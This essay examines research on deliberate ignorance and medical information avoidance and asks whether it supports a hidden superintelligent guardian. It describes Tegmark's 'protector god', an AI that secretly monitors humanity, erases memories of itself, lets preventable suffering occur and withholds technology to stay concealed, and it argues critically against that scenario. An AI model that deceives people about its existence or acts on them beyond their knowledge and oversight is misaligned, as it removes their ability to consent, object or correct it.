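# Preferring not to know, the right not to know, and consent to a hidden guardian

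## The claim that people would rather not know about a guardian

Deliberate ignorance is a person's choice not to learn the answer to a question they know of and care about, even when the answer is free. Some expectant parents, for example, ask the doctor not to tell them the sex of their child. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recounts in *Deliberate Ignorance* (2017) that James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, agreed to have his whole genome sequenced on condition that nobody tell him, or publish, his result for ApoE4, a gene variant that indicates a risk of Alzheimer's disease. Psychologists and economists study such choices. The law in many countries also recognises a right not to know, which is a right not to be told certain things about oneself, above all genetic results.

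Writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a hidden guardian, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that protects or steers humanity while concealing that it exists or that it acts. Research on people who prefer not to know seems to offer a defence of such a guardian. If most people would rather not learn when they will die, perhaps they would also rather not learn that a machine watches over them, and perhaps that preference amounts to permission. Whether the defence works depends on what researchers have measured and what the guardian hides.

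### The protector god

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve futures that might follow the arrival of superintelligence. One of them, the "protector god", is a hidden guardian. Tegmark develops it from a more modest scenario, the "gatekeeper", an AI whose only goal is to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. If researchers came close, a gatekeeper might discreetly erase their memories of the work. Tegmark reasons that people willing to accept a gatekeeper might as well let the AI look after them too. The protector god knows and can do practically everything. It maximises human happiness, but only through interventions that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many of them doubt it exists.

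The AI does this by watching all human activity closely and making changes too small for anyone to notice. Tegmark suggests that such an AI, had it been around in the 1930s, could have given Hitler a fatal stroke. It could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, or give people ideas for useful technologies while they sleep. This world could come about if the team that built the AI ceded control to it, and the AI later went into hiding and erased people's knowledge of its existence.

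A benevolent AI could also rule openly. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the twelve futures for the Future of Life Institute, includes a "benevolent dictator" scenario in which everybody knows that the AI runs society by strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. Tegmark distinguishes the dictator from the protector god by the human needs they serve, using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. The dictator flawlessly provides food, shelter, safety and pleasure. The protector god aims at a higher need, the sense that one's life has meaning and purpose, so it mostly lets people make their own decisions. It hides because, on Tegmark's account, people are happier overall when they feel free, and an AI that ruled openly would take that feeling away.

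Tegmark also describes the drawbacks of secrecy. He compares the AI to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who knew in advance of German submarine attacks on Allied convoys but intervened in only a fraction of them to protect their secret. The protector god likewise lets some preventable suffering occur to stay hidden. People also live with far less technology than the AI has discovered, since they must be able to reinvent and understand it themselves, and the AI may hold back human progress to keep its lead.

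### From survey answers to consent

Nothing in Tegmark's case for secrecy concerns what people would agree to. He argues from happiness. An argument from consent has to go by a different road, and it takes four steps:

1. Many people choose not to know painful facts that they cannot change.
2. The existence of a guardian is a painful fact that people cannot change.
3. So an informed public would choose not to know of it.
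4. What an informed public would choose counts as its consent.

The chain is a reconstruction, as no published author appears to have argued it from the survey data. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports that no established literature directly addresses even a limited governing role for a superintelligence. In a related idea from *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", before vanishing when people no longer need it. He favours this because people are happier when they steer their own lives, but he adds that programmers should not build his personal picture into an AI. A superintelligence could be silent in this sense without being secret, since anyone who wants to can study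 the laws of nature.

The reconstruction is still worth considering, because its starting point has strong support. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) reports face-to-face interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany, a sample matched to the population by age, gender, region and size of settlement. Between 86% and 90% would not want to know when they or their partner would die, or from what cause, or whether a new marriage would end in divorce. The analogy also has some merit, since a newlywed who refuses to hear about a coming divorce protects an experience that the knowledge would ruin, and Tegmark's AI hides for much the same reason.

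A guardian's existence less clearly belongs with such facts. Tegmark expects many people to like the protector god because it resembles what monotheistic religions believe in or hope for, and people have little motive to avoid news they would welcome. Keeping a guardian secret also alters events, since the AI must let some people suffer to protect its cover and must ration its technology. A public that chose not to know would therefore also be choosing to accept the suffering and the rationing, and it would have to be told about both for the choice to be informed. The German respondents faced no such choice, because they had no reason to think that declining to learn the date of their death would bring it nearer.

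The inference to what the public would choose is also weak because the German figures don't give a general rate at which people turn down bad news. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero left out events where foreknowledge seemed to have only good consequences, such as winning lottery numbers, and concentrated on events that seemed likely to produce deliberate ignorance. They offer their results as "an existence proof for these events only". Anyone extending them to a guardian needs a reason to think that learning about a guardian is more like learning about a future death or divorce than like learning the winning lottery numbers.

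The last step relies on hypothetical consent, which is agreement that people have not given but would give under stated conditions. Philosophers dispute what such agreement can authorise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* recounts that, in the tradition of John Rawls, those who hold political power must be able to justify it by reasons accessible to all citizens. This requirement is one obstacle, because a hidden AI gives citizens no reasons at all.

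### What counts as deliberate ignorance

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero call ignorance deliberate only when two conditions hold. The information must be free, or nearly free and so easy to get that the effort cannot explain why the person goes without it, and the question must matter to the person. Someone who has no interest in classic cars and does not know what they sold for at the last auction is merely indifferent.

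They describe deliberate ignorance in terms of a "knowledge space", a set of N questions of personal interest together with their answers. The person lacks the answers to Nᵢ of these questions, and does not want the answers to N_di of those. Deliberate ignorance exists when N_di is greater than zero.

The definition leaves out two kinds of ignorance that matter for a guardian. The first is unknown unknowns, questions that a person does not know exist. The definition covers only known unknowns, questions that a person knows of but cannot answer, because people cannot turn down the answer to a question that has never occurred to them. The second is ignorance that another party causes by withholding information. The paper's example is a physician who does not disclose a cancer diagnosis. The patient may know as little as one who asked the physician to say nothing, but has made no choice. In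 his shorter account, Gigerenzer calls deliberate ignorance self-chosen and "not inflicted by third parties". He contrasts it with agnotology, the study of how organisations produce ignorance in others, as the tobacco industry did when it worked to keep people unaware of the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

A guardian that had erased all knowledge of itself would fall under both exclusions, because nobody would know there was a question to ask and the AI would be withholding the answer. Tegmark's wording also allows for less complete concealment, in which people doubt the AI's existence and so must have heard that it might exist. For them the guardian is a known unknown, and they could in principle decide not to look into the rumours. But Watson could have got his result by asking for it, whereas the AI would try to make sure that anyone who looked for it found nothing. The doubters'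 decision not to look would therefore not determine what they know.

This suggests that a guardian that kept quiet by default but truthfully answered anybody who asked would fit the research better than Tegmark's does. People who preferred not to know could simply not ask. Such an AI would be unobtrusive, as Yudkowsky's is, without being hidden. Even if the four steps were otherwise sound, a preference for ignorance would favour this design at least as much as concealment, unless people also wanted to stop others from finding out.

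### Four things a person may not know

Economists draw a similar boundary. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, counts a person as actively avoiding information only if they know it is available and would avoid it even if it were free. Not getting information because one doesn't know it is available is "hardly a choice", the paper says. Its example is a teacher who knows that students have rated her course but doesn't know how well she did. She can decline to look. A teacher who had never heard of the ratings would know just as little about how she did, but not because she had declined to look.

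Put beside the definition of deliberate ignorance, this yields four things that a person may not know.

| What the person does not know | In medicine | With a guardian | Do studies of deliberate ignorance measure a preference about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a known question | Someone at risk of a disease declines a test result | Someone who has heard of a possible guardian declines proof either way | Yes |
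| That an answer is available | Someone at risk has never heard that there is a test | Someone wonders about a guardian and assumes that nobody could ever tell | No |
| That the question exists | Someone has never heard of the disease | The idea of a guardian has never crossed anyone's mind | No |
| That someone is acting on them | A doctor conceals a diagnosis and treats the patient under a pretext | The AI averts a war and people thank their luck | No |

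The patient in the bottom row may already have the question, having wondered about cancer for months, without suspecting that the doctor has the answer and is already acting on it. The protector god at its most secretive would put everybody in both of the last two rows, because the question would never have occurred to them and they would not know that an AI was acting on them.

The research measures preferences about the answers to known questions. An interviewer put the question to each German respondent at home and asked them to suppose that an answer was available. Studies of behaviour also concern questions that participants know about. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff in which participants could be tested for two herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, a sexually transmitted infection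 that most of them thought more serious. Giving up money to avoid a result is good evidence of not wanting it, but everyone who did so knew about the virus, the test and the person holding the result.

It is easy to mistake being content without knowing something for choosing not to know it. Golman and colleagues open their review with Othello, who remembers sleeping well before he heard of his wife's supposed infidelity and says of a robbed man, "Let him not know't, and he's not robb'd at all". By the review's criterion, Othello had not avoided anything, because he didn't know there was anything to find out. His sleeping well shows that ignorance can be comfortable, but not that he would have chosen it, and a few lines later he demands proof.

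Researchers would have difficulty measuring the other preferences directly, because asking about them reveals the possibility of a guardian. Anyone asked "Would you want to know whether a hidden AI protects you?" can then learn the answer or live with the suspicion, but can't return to their earlier untroubled state. Questions about death do not have this effect, because everybody knows that they will die. The Germans who said no were declining to learn the date and the cause. The closest parallel would be people who knew they had a guardian but did not want to hear which of their lucky escapes it had arranged. The divorce question is closer to the hidden case because people decline to learn the fact itself, though newlyweds already know that marriages can end.

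Tegmark's AI might avoid the difficulty because it can erase memories. It could tell people everything, ask whether they wanted to keep knowing, and erase the memory of the conversation for those who said no. Those people would be giving up knowledge they already had and any chance to change their minds, which is much more than the German interviewers asked of anyone.

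## How many people choose not to know, and about what

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero put the same ten questions to 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, using the same survey company and quota method in both countries. The interviewers could explain misunderstood questions, but they did not know which hypotheses the answers would test. Five questions were about death and divorce, and the other five were about what the researchers call positive events, where an answer might spoil a surprise or end the suspense.

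| Question | Would not want to know, Germany | Would not want to know, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| When your partner will die | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| From what cause your partner will die | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| When you will die | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| From what cause you will die | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| How a football match you have recorded ended | 76.9% | 70.4% |
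| What you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% | 44.6% |
| Whether a sapphire you bought on holiday is genuine | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% | 34.7% |

Some respondents answered neither yes nor no. A third of the Germans were uncertain whether they wanted to know their Christmas presents in advance, and only 6.8% wanted to. When asked about learning their child's sex, 16.3% would have left the decision to their partner, and 43.4% wanted to know, slightly more than the share who did not.

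Only 1.1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards wanted every answer. The other 99% or so include anyone who wanted nine answers but asked a friend not to reveal a football score, so the figures don't show that nearly everyone prefers ignorance. The Max Planck Society's press summary of the surveys, *No spoilers! Most people don't want to know their future*, also has a title broader than the evidence, which covers only ten hand-picked events. Some of the ten don't concern the future, since the match is over and the sapphire is already either genuine or fake.

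### Life after death and a god-like entity

Of the ten questions, only the one about the afterlife concerns a fact about the world at large, as the existence of a hidden guardian would be. Across both countries, 50.4% of people did not want to know the answer. Most people in Germany preferred not to know, while most in Spain wanted to know. Among people who had attended no religious service in the past month, 54.2% preferred not to know, compared with 36.1% of those who had attended four or more.

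A later German survey included a question closer to the case of a hidden guardian. *Age Differences in Deliberate Ignorance* (Hertwig, Woike and Schupp, 2021) analysed interviews with 1,910 adults aged 21 to 99, a sample that roughly matched the German population. Interviewers described 13 situations and asked whether the person would want to know in each. In one situation, science would soon be able to establish conclusively whether a god-like entity exists, and 53.3% of men and 54.8% of women preferred not to know.

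More than half of the respondents would decline proof of whether a god exists, and a defender of the hidden guardian could cite this result because it also concerns a powerful being that might be watching over everyone. But some believers may decline because they fear hearing that there is no god, whereas a guardian's secret is that it exists. Other people may already feel sure of the answer and see no point in confirming it. Neither survey included a question about people's reasons. Even if the figures did carry over to a guardian, a little under half of the public would want to be told, and keeping the secret from everyone would override their wishes.

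Another of the 13 situations is relevant to the guardian's methods, because Tegmark's AI monitors all human activity. Respondents imagined that they had lived in East Germany and could find out from their file whether friends or relatives had informed on them to the Stasi, the secret police. Of the men, 35.7% preferred not to know, as did 41.2% of the women. Roughly six in ten respondents would want to know, even though the surveillance was long over and they could not undo it.

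Across all 13 situations, the share of people who preferred not to know ranged from about 90% for the exact date of their death to about 21% for the authenticity of an antique statue, with a median of 51%. Only 1.2% of people wanted to know in every situation, and only 2.8% didn't want to know in any.

### Avoiding medical information

Medicine supplies far more data than any other field, and much of it concerns what people did rather than what they said they would do. In *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) combined 92 studies with six datasets from an American health survey, covering 564,497 participants in 25 countries. They estimated that 30.3% of people avoided medical information or were likely to (95% confidence interval 26.5% to 34.1%), and made separate estimates for five diseases.

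| Disease | Share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8% to 35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3% to 34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6% to 38.9% |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0% to 54.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8% to 80.7% |

The order fits the idea that people avoid information they can't use. Patients can manage diabetes for decades, while Huntington's and Alzheimer's, two diseases that destroy nerve cells in the brain, have no cure. But the pattern is less certain than the ranking suggests. The intervals overlap, and the one for Alzheimer's, which is based on three studies, is wide enough to include almost any rate. A single American study of HIV also supplied nearly two-thirds of the participants, so the large total is less reassuring than it seems.

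The 30% figure measures information avoidance, which is broader than deliberate ignorance. Offer and colleagues counted people who stayed away from doctors, refused a test or never came back for a test result, as well as people who said they avoided information or were likely to. Someone who doesn't return to an HIV clinic may dread the result, but may also have no time off work or no way of getting there. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, calls a deliberate choice not to know "one possibility" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health*. People with health insurance, a job or a higher income avoided information somewhat less, which suggests that practical obstacles account for part of the total.

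The meta-analysis also reports how avoidance correlates with other characteristics, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. People avoided information more if they expected stigma (0.36) or felt overloaded with information (0.26). They avoided it less if they felt able to manage their own health (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). On average, avoidance was not related to gender, race or, more surprisingly, how threatened people felt by the disease. If people avoided medical information mainly because it might be frightening, we would expect those who felt most threatened to avoid it most. Individual studies did find links with perceived threat, but in both directions, so they cancelled out.

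People who trust doctors more avoid information less. The correlation is modest, since trust accounts for only about 6% of the variation in avoidance, and nearly all the studies were observational, so they cannot show that distrust causes avoidance. But they give no support to the idea that people decline information because they trust whoever holds it, since in that case we would expect people with more trust to avoid information more.

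### Measuring the preference across subjects

Surveys about death and studies of HIV clinics are hard to compare because their participants and questions differ. In *Measuring Information Preferences*, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020) built a scale on which the same person answers questions about several parts of life. Three of its 13 items are about health, three are about money, five are about how other people see the respondent, and two are general. Most items describe a situation. In one, a doctor could estimate your life expectancy from a series of questions. In another, you gave a toast at your best friend's wedding and could find out what the guests really thought of it. People choose one of four answers, ranging from "definitely don't want to know" to "definitely want to know".

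In the first of three online studies, 380 participants chose not to know in 32% of all answers. They refused least often, about 21% of the time, to learn the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the price of theatre tickets that a friend had bought with the respondent's credit card. They refused most often, 51% of the time, to learn how much money they would now have if they had put their retirement savings into a different fund.

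The preference was fairly stable. When 499 people filled in the scale twice, four weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.64. The preference was also somewhat related to behaviour. In the third study, 1,459 participants were offered real information on websites, such as a calculator for their retirement income or a test of their risk of burnout. Ho and colleagues found that each extra point on the four-point scale multiplied the odds of accepting by 1.83. An older scale, which used general statements such as "I would rather not know", did not predict these choices. People's general statements about ignorance seem to be a poor guide to what they will do when offered a particular fact.

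Participants turned down the websites far more often than they had refused the imaginary offers. The share who declined ranged from 37%, for the effects of climate change where they lived, to 87%, for an algorithm's reading of their personality from a photograph. Not all of this was deliberate ignorance, because the participants were doing short surveys for small payments and visiting a website took extra, unpaid time. The rates also varied for reasons unrelated to the websites' subjects, as 77% declined the retirement calculator in one round of the study and 56% in the other.

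### Why the rates differ so widely

Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. About nine in ten Germans would refuse to learn the date of their death, but between 21% and 44% of the participants in the three studies by Ho and colleagues refused an estimate of their life expectancy. Both concern when a person will die, but an exact date is fixed, while an estimate leaves room to live longer and perhaps a reason to change one's habits. Part of the gap may instead come from the respondents' ages. Ho's online participants were in their thirties on average and Hertwig's were in their fifties, and Hertwig and colleagues found that older people more often prefer not to know.

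The sapphire and statue questions are more closely comparable, because both surveys took place in Germany and asked people whether they would have an expensive purchase authenticated. Nearly half said no for the sapphire, and about a fifth said no for the statue. The sapphire test cost 50 euros, and respondents were told that they could neither return the stone nor complain. The statue's owner had an expert friend who offered to look at it. Because of the fee, the sapphire question does not strictly meet the researchers' definition of deliberate ignorance. Some people who said no may have thought the test was a waste of money.

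Within a single survey, too, fewer people refuse information they can use. When Hertwig and colleagues asked about a genetic test for an incurable disease that shortens life, 53% preferred not to know. The figure was between 41% and 42% for a free test covering several conditions, including heart disease and type 2 diabetes, whose risk people can lower. The difference is real but small, so the lack of a remedy cannot by itself explain why nine in ten refuse to hear about their own death.

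Finally, results can vary with whether the choice is real or hypothetical, though the two are sometimes close. When Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked hypothetically about the sex of an unborn child, 35% of respondents in Spain and 40% in Germany did not want to know. They compare these figures with two studies of expectant parents. Kooper and colleagues (2012) asked 210 Dutch women who were having a prenatal test, and 31% did not want to be told. Shipp and colleagues (2004) asked 1,340 women and their partners in Boston just before an ultrasound scan, and 42% did not want to know.

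Parents understand this choice well, and neither answer is frightening. When the news could be grave, rates are harder to generalize across settings. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which only 7% of people at high risk of Huntington's disease took the genetic test, a far higher rate of refusal than the 40% in the meta-analysis. *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening*, a field experiment in China that varied the price of a diabetes test, found that some people avoided the test even when it was free and took no effort.

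### What "people prefer not to know" can mean

If people had a general preference for not knowing, those who refused one answer would tend to refuse others. In the 2017 survey, Germans who did not want to know when they would die also tended not to want to know the cause (a correlation of 0.83), but they were only slightly more likely than other Germans to not want to know whether there is life after death (0.16). In Spain, the second correlation was 0.12. Because almost everybody prefers not to know the date of their death, the correlations with the afterlife question could not have been much above 0.4, but they are still low.

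Ho and colleagues found more consistency. People's preferences for information about health, money and personal characteristics correlated between 0.39 and 0.54, so some people tend to avoid information in several parts of life. The same person could still be eager for one kind of news and avoid another.

People also want information that is of no use to them. *Why Most Australians Consider It Valuable to Find Harmless Abnormalities* (2026) starts from the observation that people commonly want a diagnostic test even after hearing that it has risks and will not benefit their health. If the German interviewers had asked about such tests instead of deaths and divorces, they might have reported that people want to know too much.

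Whether people prefer not to know therefore depends on the question. In the two countries surveyed, almost everyone would refuse to learn when or from what they will die, or whether they will divorce. Most people accept medical information in general. The public is evenly split on wanting to know whether there is an afterlife or a god.

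## Why people choose not to know

A good account of deliberate ignorance has to explain both why some people refuse to hear when they will die and why others want a medical test that can't help them. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero distinguish four motives for preferring ignorance. People may want to avoid the distress of bad news, keep the pleasure of suspense, or gain an advantage, like a banker who can later deny having seen the risks. They may also want to be impartial, which is why researchers in a drug trial arrange not to know which patients received the drug. The first three motives might lead someone to prefer not to know about a hidden guardian, but impartiality has little to do with that choice.

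### The regret model

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero built a model of the first two motives, distress and suspense. It rests on anticipated regret, which is regret that a person expects to feel after a choice and takes into account when making it. For someone who could find out when they will die, it works like this:

1. Give each possible answer j a value, vⱼ, equal to the benefit of knowing it minus the cost. Learning that one will die young helps with planning the time left, but it is frightening.
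2. Set the value of staying ignorant at zero, so that vⱼ measures how much better or worse off the person would be for having asked.
3. For each answer, work out the regret that each choice would bring, which is the gap between that choice and the better one. If vⱼ is −10, a person who asked has a regret of 10 and a person who didn't ask has none. If vⱼ is +10, it is the other way round.
4. Compare the largest regret that each choice could bring, and pick the choice where it is smaller.

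The researchers illustrate this with a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old, using made-up values.

| | Short life (under 72) | About average (72 to 80) | Long life (over 80) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 20:** value of knowing | −10 | 0 | +10 | |
| Regret from asking | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Regret from not asking | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Aged 50:** value of knowing | −50 | 0 | +20 | |
| Regret from asking | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
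| Regret from not asking | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The 20-year-old could choose either option, because each risks a regret of 10. The 50-year-old prefers not to know, because asking risks a regret of 50, compared with 20 for not asking.

The regret rule does not depend on how likely each answer is. Suppose the 50-year-old had a 10% chance of a short life and a 50% chance of a long one. Knowing would then be worth +5 on average (0.1 × −50 plus 0.5 × 20), so someone who went by averages would ask, but someone who followed the regret rule would still decline. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero prefer this rule partly because people can seldom estimate such chances, for example the chance that their own marriage will fail.

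The same calculation applies to pleasant events, where knowing removes the suspense. But the model applies only if knowing has both good and bad consequences, and only if people who choose ignorance later find out what they turned down. Parents who decline to hear their child's sex, for example, learn it at the birth, and without that later discovery they would have nothing to regret.

### How the model's predictions fared

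The interviewers in Germany and Spain also offered respondents a choice between a sure sum and a lottery with an even chance of €100 or nothing. Someone who takes €40 instead of playing is risk averse, because the lottery is worth €50 on average. The regret model implies that people who are prone to regret should take the sure sum, because the lottery is then not played out and they never learn what they missed. They should also decline information, although we might expect risk-averse people to want more of it because they like certainty. Finally, they should buy more insurance, accepting a small certain loss to avoid reproaching themselves after a large one.

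A further prediction is that people want to know less as an event gets closer, because the values grow steeper. Steeper values have this effect only if the pain of bad news grows faster than the pleasure of good news. If the 20-year-old's values all grew fivefold, to −50, 0 and +50, each choice could lead to a regret of 50 and the person would still be undecided.

| Who should more often prefer not to know | Comparisons in the predicted direction | Difference in percentage points |
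|---|---|---|
| People who avoid risk when they could win money | 10 of 10 | 4.0 on average |
| People who avoid risk when they could lose money | 9 of 10 | 3.2 on average |
| People who buy optional insurance | 33 of 40 | 1.8 to 4.1 on average, depending on the policy |
| People over 50 compared with those under 36, for events that age brings closer | 6 of 6 | 1.5 to 7.8, depending on the question |

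The differences are nearly always in the expected direction, but they are small. The comparisons are also not independent, because the same 2,018 people answered all the questions, and those who did not want to know one thing about death usually did not want to know the others.

Part of the apparent effect of insurance may be a difference between countries, because the comparison pools Germans and Spaniards. In Germany, 76% of respondents had personal liability insurance and 44% had legal expenses insurance, against 23% and 5% in Spain. Germans also preferred not to know more often than Spaniards on seven of the ten questions. For both policies, the prediction failed only on the questions about Christmas presents and the sapphire, two of the three on which Spaniards more often preferred not to know. Household insurance gives better support, because it is about equally common in both countries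 and nine of its ten comparisons went in the predicted direction.

Age is an imperfect stand-in for closeness to an event, since older people may differ in other ways. When the researchers controlled for respondents' other characteristics, the effect of age disappeared for one of the four questions about death, which was when the respondent would die. That question is the model's worked example. The researchers also didn't ask people how much regret they expected to feel, so the surveys are consistent with regret as the cause but leave the model's central steps untested.

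### When beliefs themselves please or hurt

A rival explanation is that beliefs can be pleasant or painful in themselves, even when people don't compare their choice with the alternative. Economists call this belief-based utility. They have traditionally valued information only for the better decisions it allows, which implies that free information can do no harm, since a person can always ignore it. Golman and colleagues review theories that drop the assumption that information matters only for decisions.

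Suppose someone has a 50% chance of having an untreatable disease. On a scale from 0 to 100, their peace of mind would be 100 if they were sure they were healthy and 20 if they were sure they were ill. While unsure, they manage to put the matter aside, and their peace of mind is 80. A test would leave them at 100 or 20 with equal chances, an average of 60, so they decline it. If a treatment raised the bad case from 20 to 70, the average would be 85 and they would take the test. Someone whose doubts tormented them, leaving their peace of mind at 40, would take the test even without a treatment.

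People are more willing to be tested for a condition when it can be treated. In a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi that Golman and colleagues cite, between 33% and 47% were willing to take a test when there was no treatment, and between 80% and 93% when there was one. This doesn't favour one account over the other, because a treatment also raises the benefit of knowing in the regret model.

Simple versions of the belief account have trouble with two other facts. They predict far more avoidance than researchers observe, and people even pay for information that can't change their decisions. They also fail to explain why people avoid news more when they expect it to be bad. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, deal with both problems by bringing in attention. In their model, a belief affects people's happiness only to the extent that they think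 about it, and news makes them think about it more. The wish to know is then the sum of three parts:

wish to know = practical value + curiosity + motivated attention

Curiosity, the urge to settle a question already on one's mind, always favours finding out. Motivated attention, the wish to dwell on pleasant beliefs and turn away from painful ones, can favour either knowing or not knowing. A person declines information when these two motives, taken together, weigh against it.

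In one experiment, 498 people took an online test of how well they read facial expressions. Each person then saw two scores and could find out which was their own by doing a dull three-minute task without pay. When both scores were below average, so the news could only be bad, 46% started the task, compared with 66% of those who could only get good news. In another experiment, the researchers offered a bonus of either 5 cents or $1 for a good result. The larger bonus raised the share who worked to see their exact score from 34% to 47%, although everyone would learn anyway whether they had won the bonus. People apparently become more curious about a question when more depends on the answer, even if knowing the answer changes nothing.

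Both accounts assume that people choose based on how they expect to feel, and those expectations can be wrong. The review by Golman and colleagues describes a study of patients whose bowel surgery left them with an external bag. Patients whose condition was permanent grew happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Those who might later have the surgery reversed started out slightly happier but grew more miserable, apparently because the uncertainty kept them from adapting.

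### Ignorance as an excuse or a spur

People can also use ignorance to influence what they or others do. The best-studied case is ignorance that excuses a selfish choice. In a game devised by Dana, Weber and Kuang, one player chooses between option A, which pays that player $6, and option B, which pays $5. In one version, the other player gets $1 from A and $5 from B, so taking the extra dollar costs the other player $4. In the other version, those payments are swapped, and A is better for both. The chooser doesn't know which version applies but can find out, privately and for free. Only 56% chose to find out, and more people took the $6 than when the experimenters showed them both players' payoffs.

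*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of variations of this game, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Across these studies, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. When participants could choose whether to see this information, the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when they received it automatically. The researchers report evidence that people wanted an excuse that would let them keep thinking well of themselves. Vu also suggests that moralising about a choice encourages people to avoid the information, though this idea still needs systematic testing.

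Some participants may not have bothered to look. But in related experiments by Grossman and van der Weele, more people looked after making their choice than before, when the answer could still have embarrassed them. People also choose ignorance less often when it gives them a weaker excuse. In *To know or not to know?*, Capraro and Kuilder (2015) told participants which option was fair and which would benefit them at another person's expense. Only about 10% then declined an offer to see the exact amounts.

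Ignorance can also protect a person's motivation. In an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner, also described by Golman and colleagues, workers did a tedious task at a piece rate of either €1 or €0.10. 31.6% of those given the choice preferred not to learn their rate until they had finished. They performed as well as people who knew they were on the high rate, and better than people who knew they were on the low one. Many said afterwards that they didn't want a low rate to discourage them or a high one to put them under pressure. This resembles Tegmark's reason for hiding the protector god, which is to preserve people's sense of purpose.

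### When a partner might find out

In all these cases people can stay ignorant if they want to, but sometimes someone else reveals what they would have preferred not to learn. *Ignorance is bliss* (Cerrone, Feri and Neary, 2023) gives the example of a diner who orders the reliable spaghetti over a risotto that is sometimes superb. She never finds out what she missed if she eats alone, but she does if her friend orders the risotto and it is superb.

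In an online experiment, participants chose between £3.50 for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of £10. Nearly everyone took the £3.50. They could then learn what the lottery would have paid, or avoid finding out by copying out a password of 20 random characters. Of 757 people, 110 (14.5%) copied out the password. The researchers classed them as regret averse, although others may also have feared regret but been more curious than afraid.

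Everyone then faced the choice again with a partner. Each partner had a separate lottery, but either could remain ignorant only if both chose not to learn. Of the 61 regret-averse participants who expected their partner to choose ignorance, 56 (92%) also chose it. Of the 46 who expected their partner to learn, 20 (43%) switched to learning.

These 20 people had not necessarily become curious, since copying out the password was wasted effort if a partner's choice was going to reveal the result anyway. Participants also guessed their partner's choice only after making their own, so some may have assumed that the partner would choose as they had. But the experiment shows that people can reverse their choice when they no longer control whether they stay ignorant. Of the 71 participants who had earlier wanted to learn the result and expected their partner to choose ignorance, 23 chose ignorance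 too, perhaps to spare the partner.

### What each model predicts for a guardian

The models apply only to people who have at least wondered whether a guardian exists. The values below are illustrative, as nobody has measured them. They show what people would have to feel for each model to predict that they would rather not know.

Three people illustrate the regret model. Anna would feel that her life was no longer her own if she learned of a guardian, and she could do nothing about it. Ben would feel the same, but the guardian he has in mind would listen to objections and answer requests for help, which makes knowing about it worth 70 points more. Clara hopes there is a guardian and would be crushed to hear that there isn't.

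| | Value of knowing, if there is a guardian | Value of knowing, if there is none | Largest regret from asking | Largest regret from not asking | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −40 | +10 | 40 | 10 | Would rather not know |
| Ben | +30 | +10 | 0 | 30 | Wants to know |
| Clara | +30 | −40 | 40 | 30 | Would rather not know |

Only Anna's case fits the argument for a hidden guardian. Clara also chooses not to know, but she dreads learning that nobody is watching over her. If a guardian exists, it would be keeping good news from her.

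Anna and Ben differ only in whether they can do anything with the knowledge. Someone who learns the fixed date of their death is powerless because nobody can change it. Anna is also powerless, but only because the guardian doesn't respond to people, and a guardian could be built that does. The regret model therefore predicts that people will be most likely to choose not to know about the guardian that gives them the least say. Tegmark's protector god lets some people suffer so that it can stay hidden. For a parent whose child it could have cured, the benefit of finding out and asking for help might outweigh any loss of a feeling of freedom.

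If the guardian were perfectly concealed, people who declined to ask would never discover what they had missed, so the model's condition that the truth comes out later would not be met. If we apply the logic of the spaghetti anyway, ignorance carries no risk of regret, even for Ben, who would be 30 points better off knowing. A guardian that hid well enough could seriously harm people without their ever regretting that they hadn't asked. They would lack regret because of the concealment, so its absence could not show that they had been right to prefer ignorance.

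The belief account gives similar results. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a guardian exists. Their peace of mind is 95 while they are unsure, but would be 100 if they knew there was no guardian and 40 if they knew there was one. Finding out would leave them at 88 on average (0.2 × 40 plus 0.8 × 100), so they would rather not know. But they would want to find out if knowing that the guardian exists had a use worth more than 35 points. People who would welcome the guardian's existence, and would not much mind its absence, want to know from the start.

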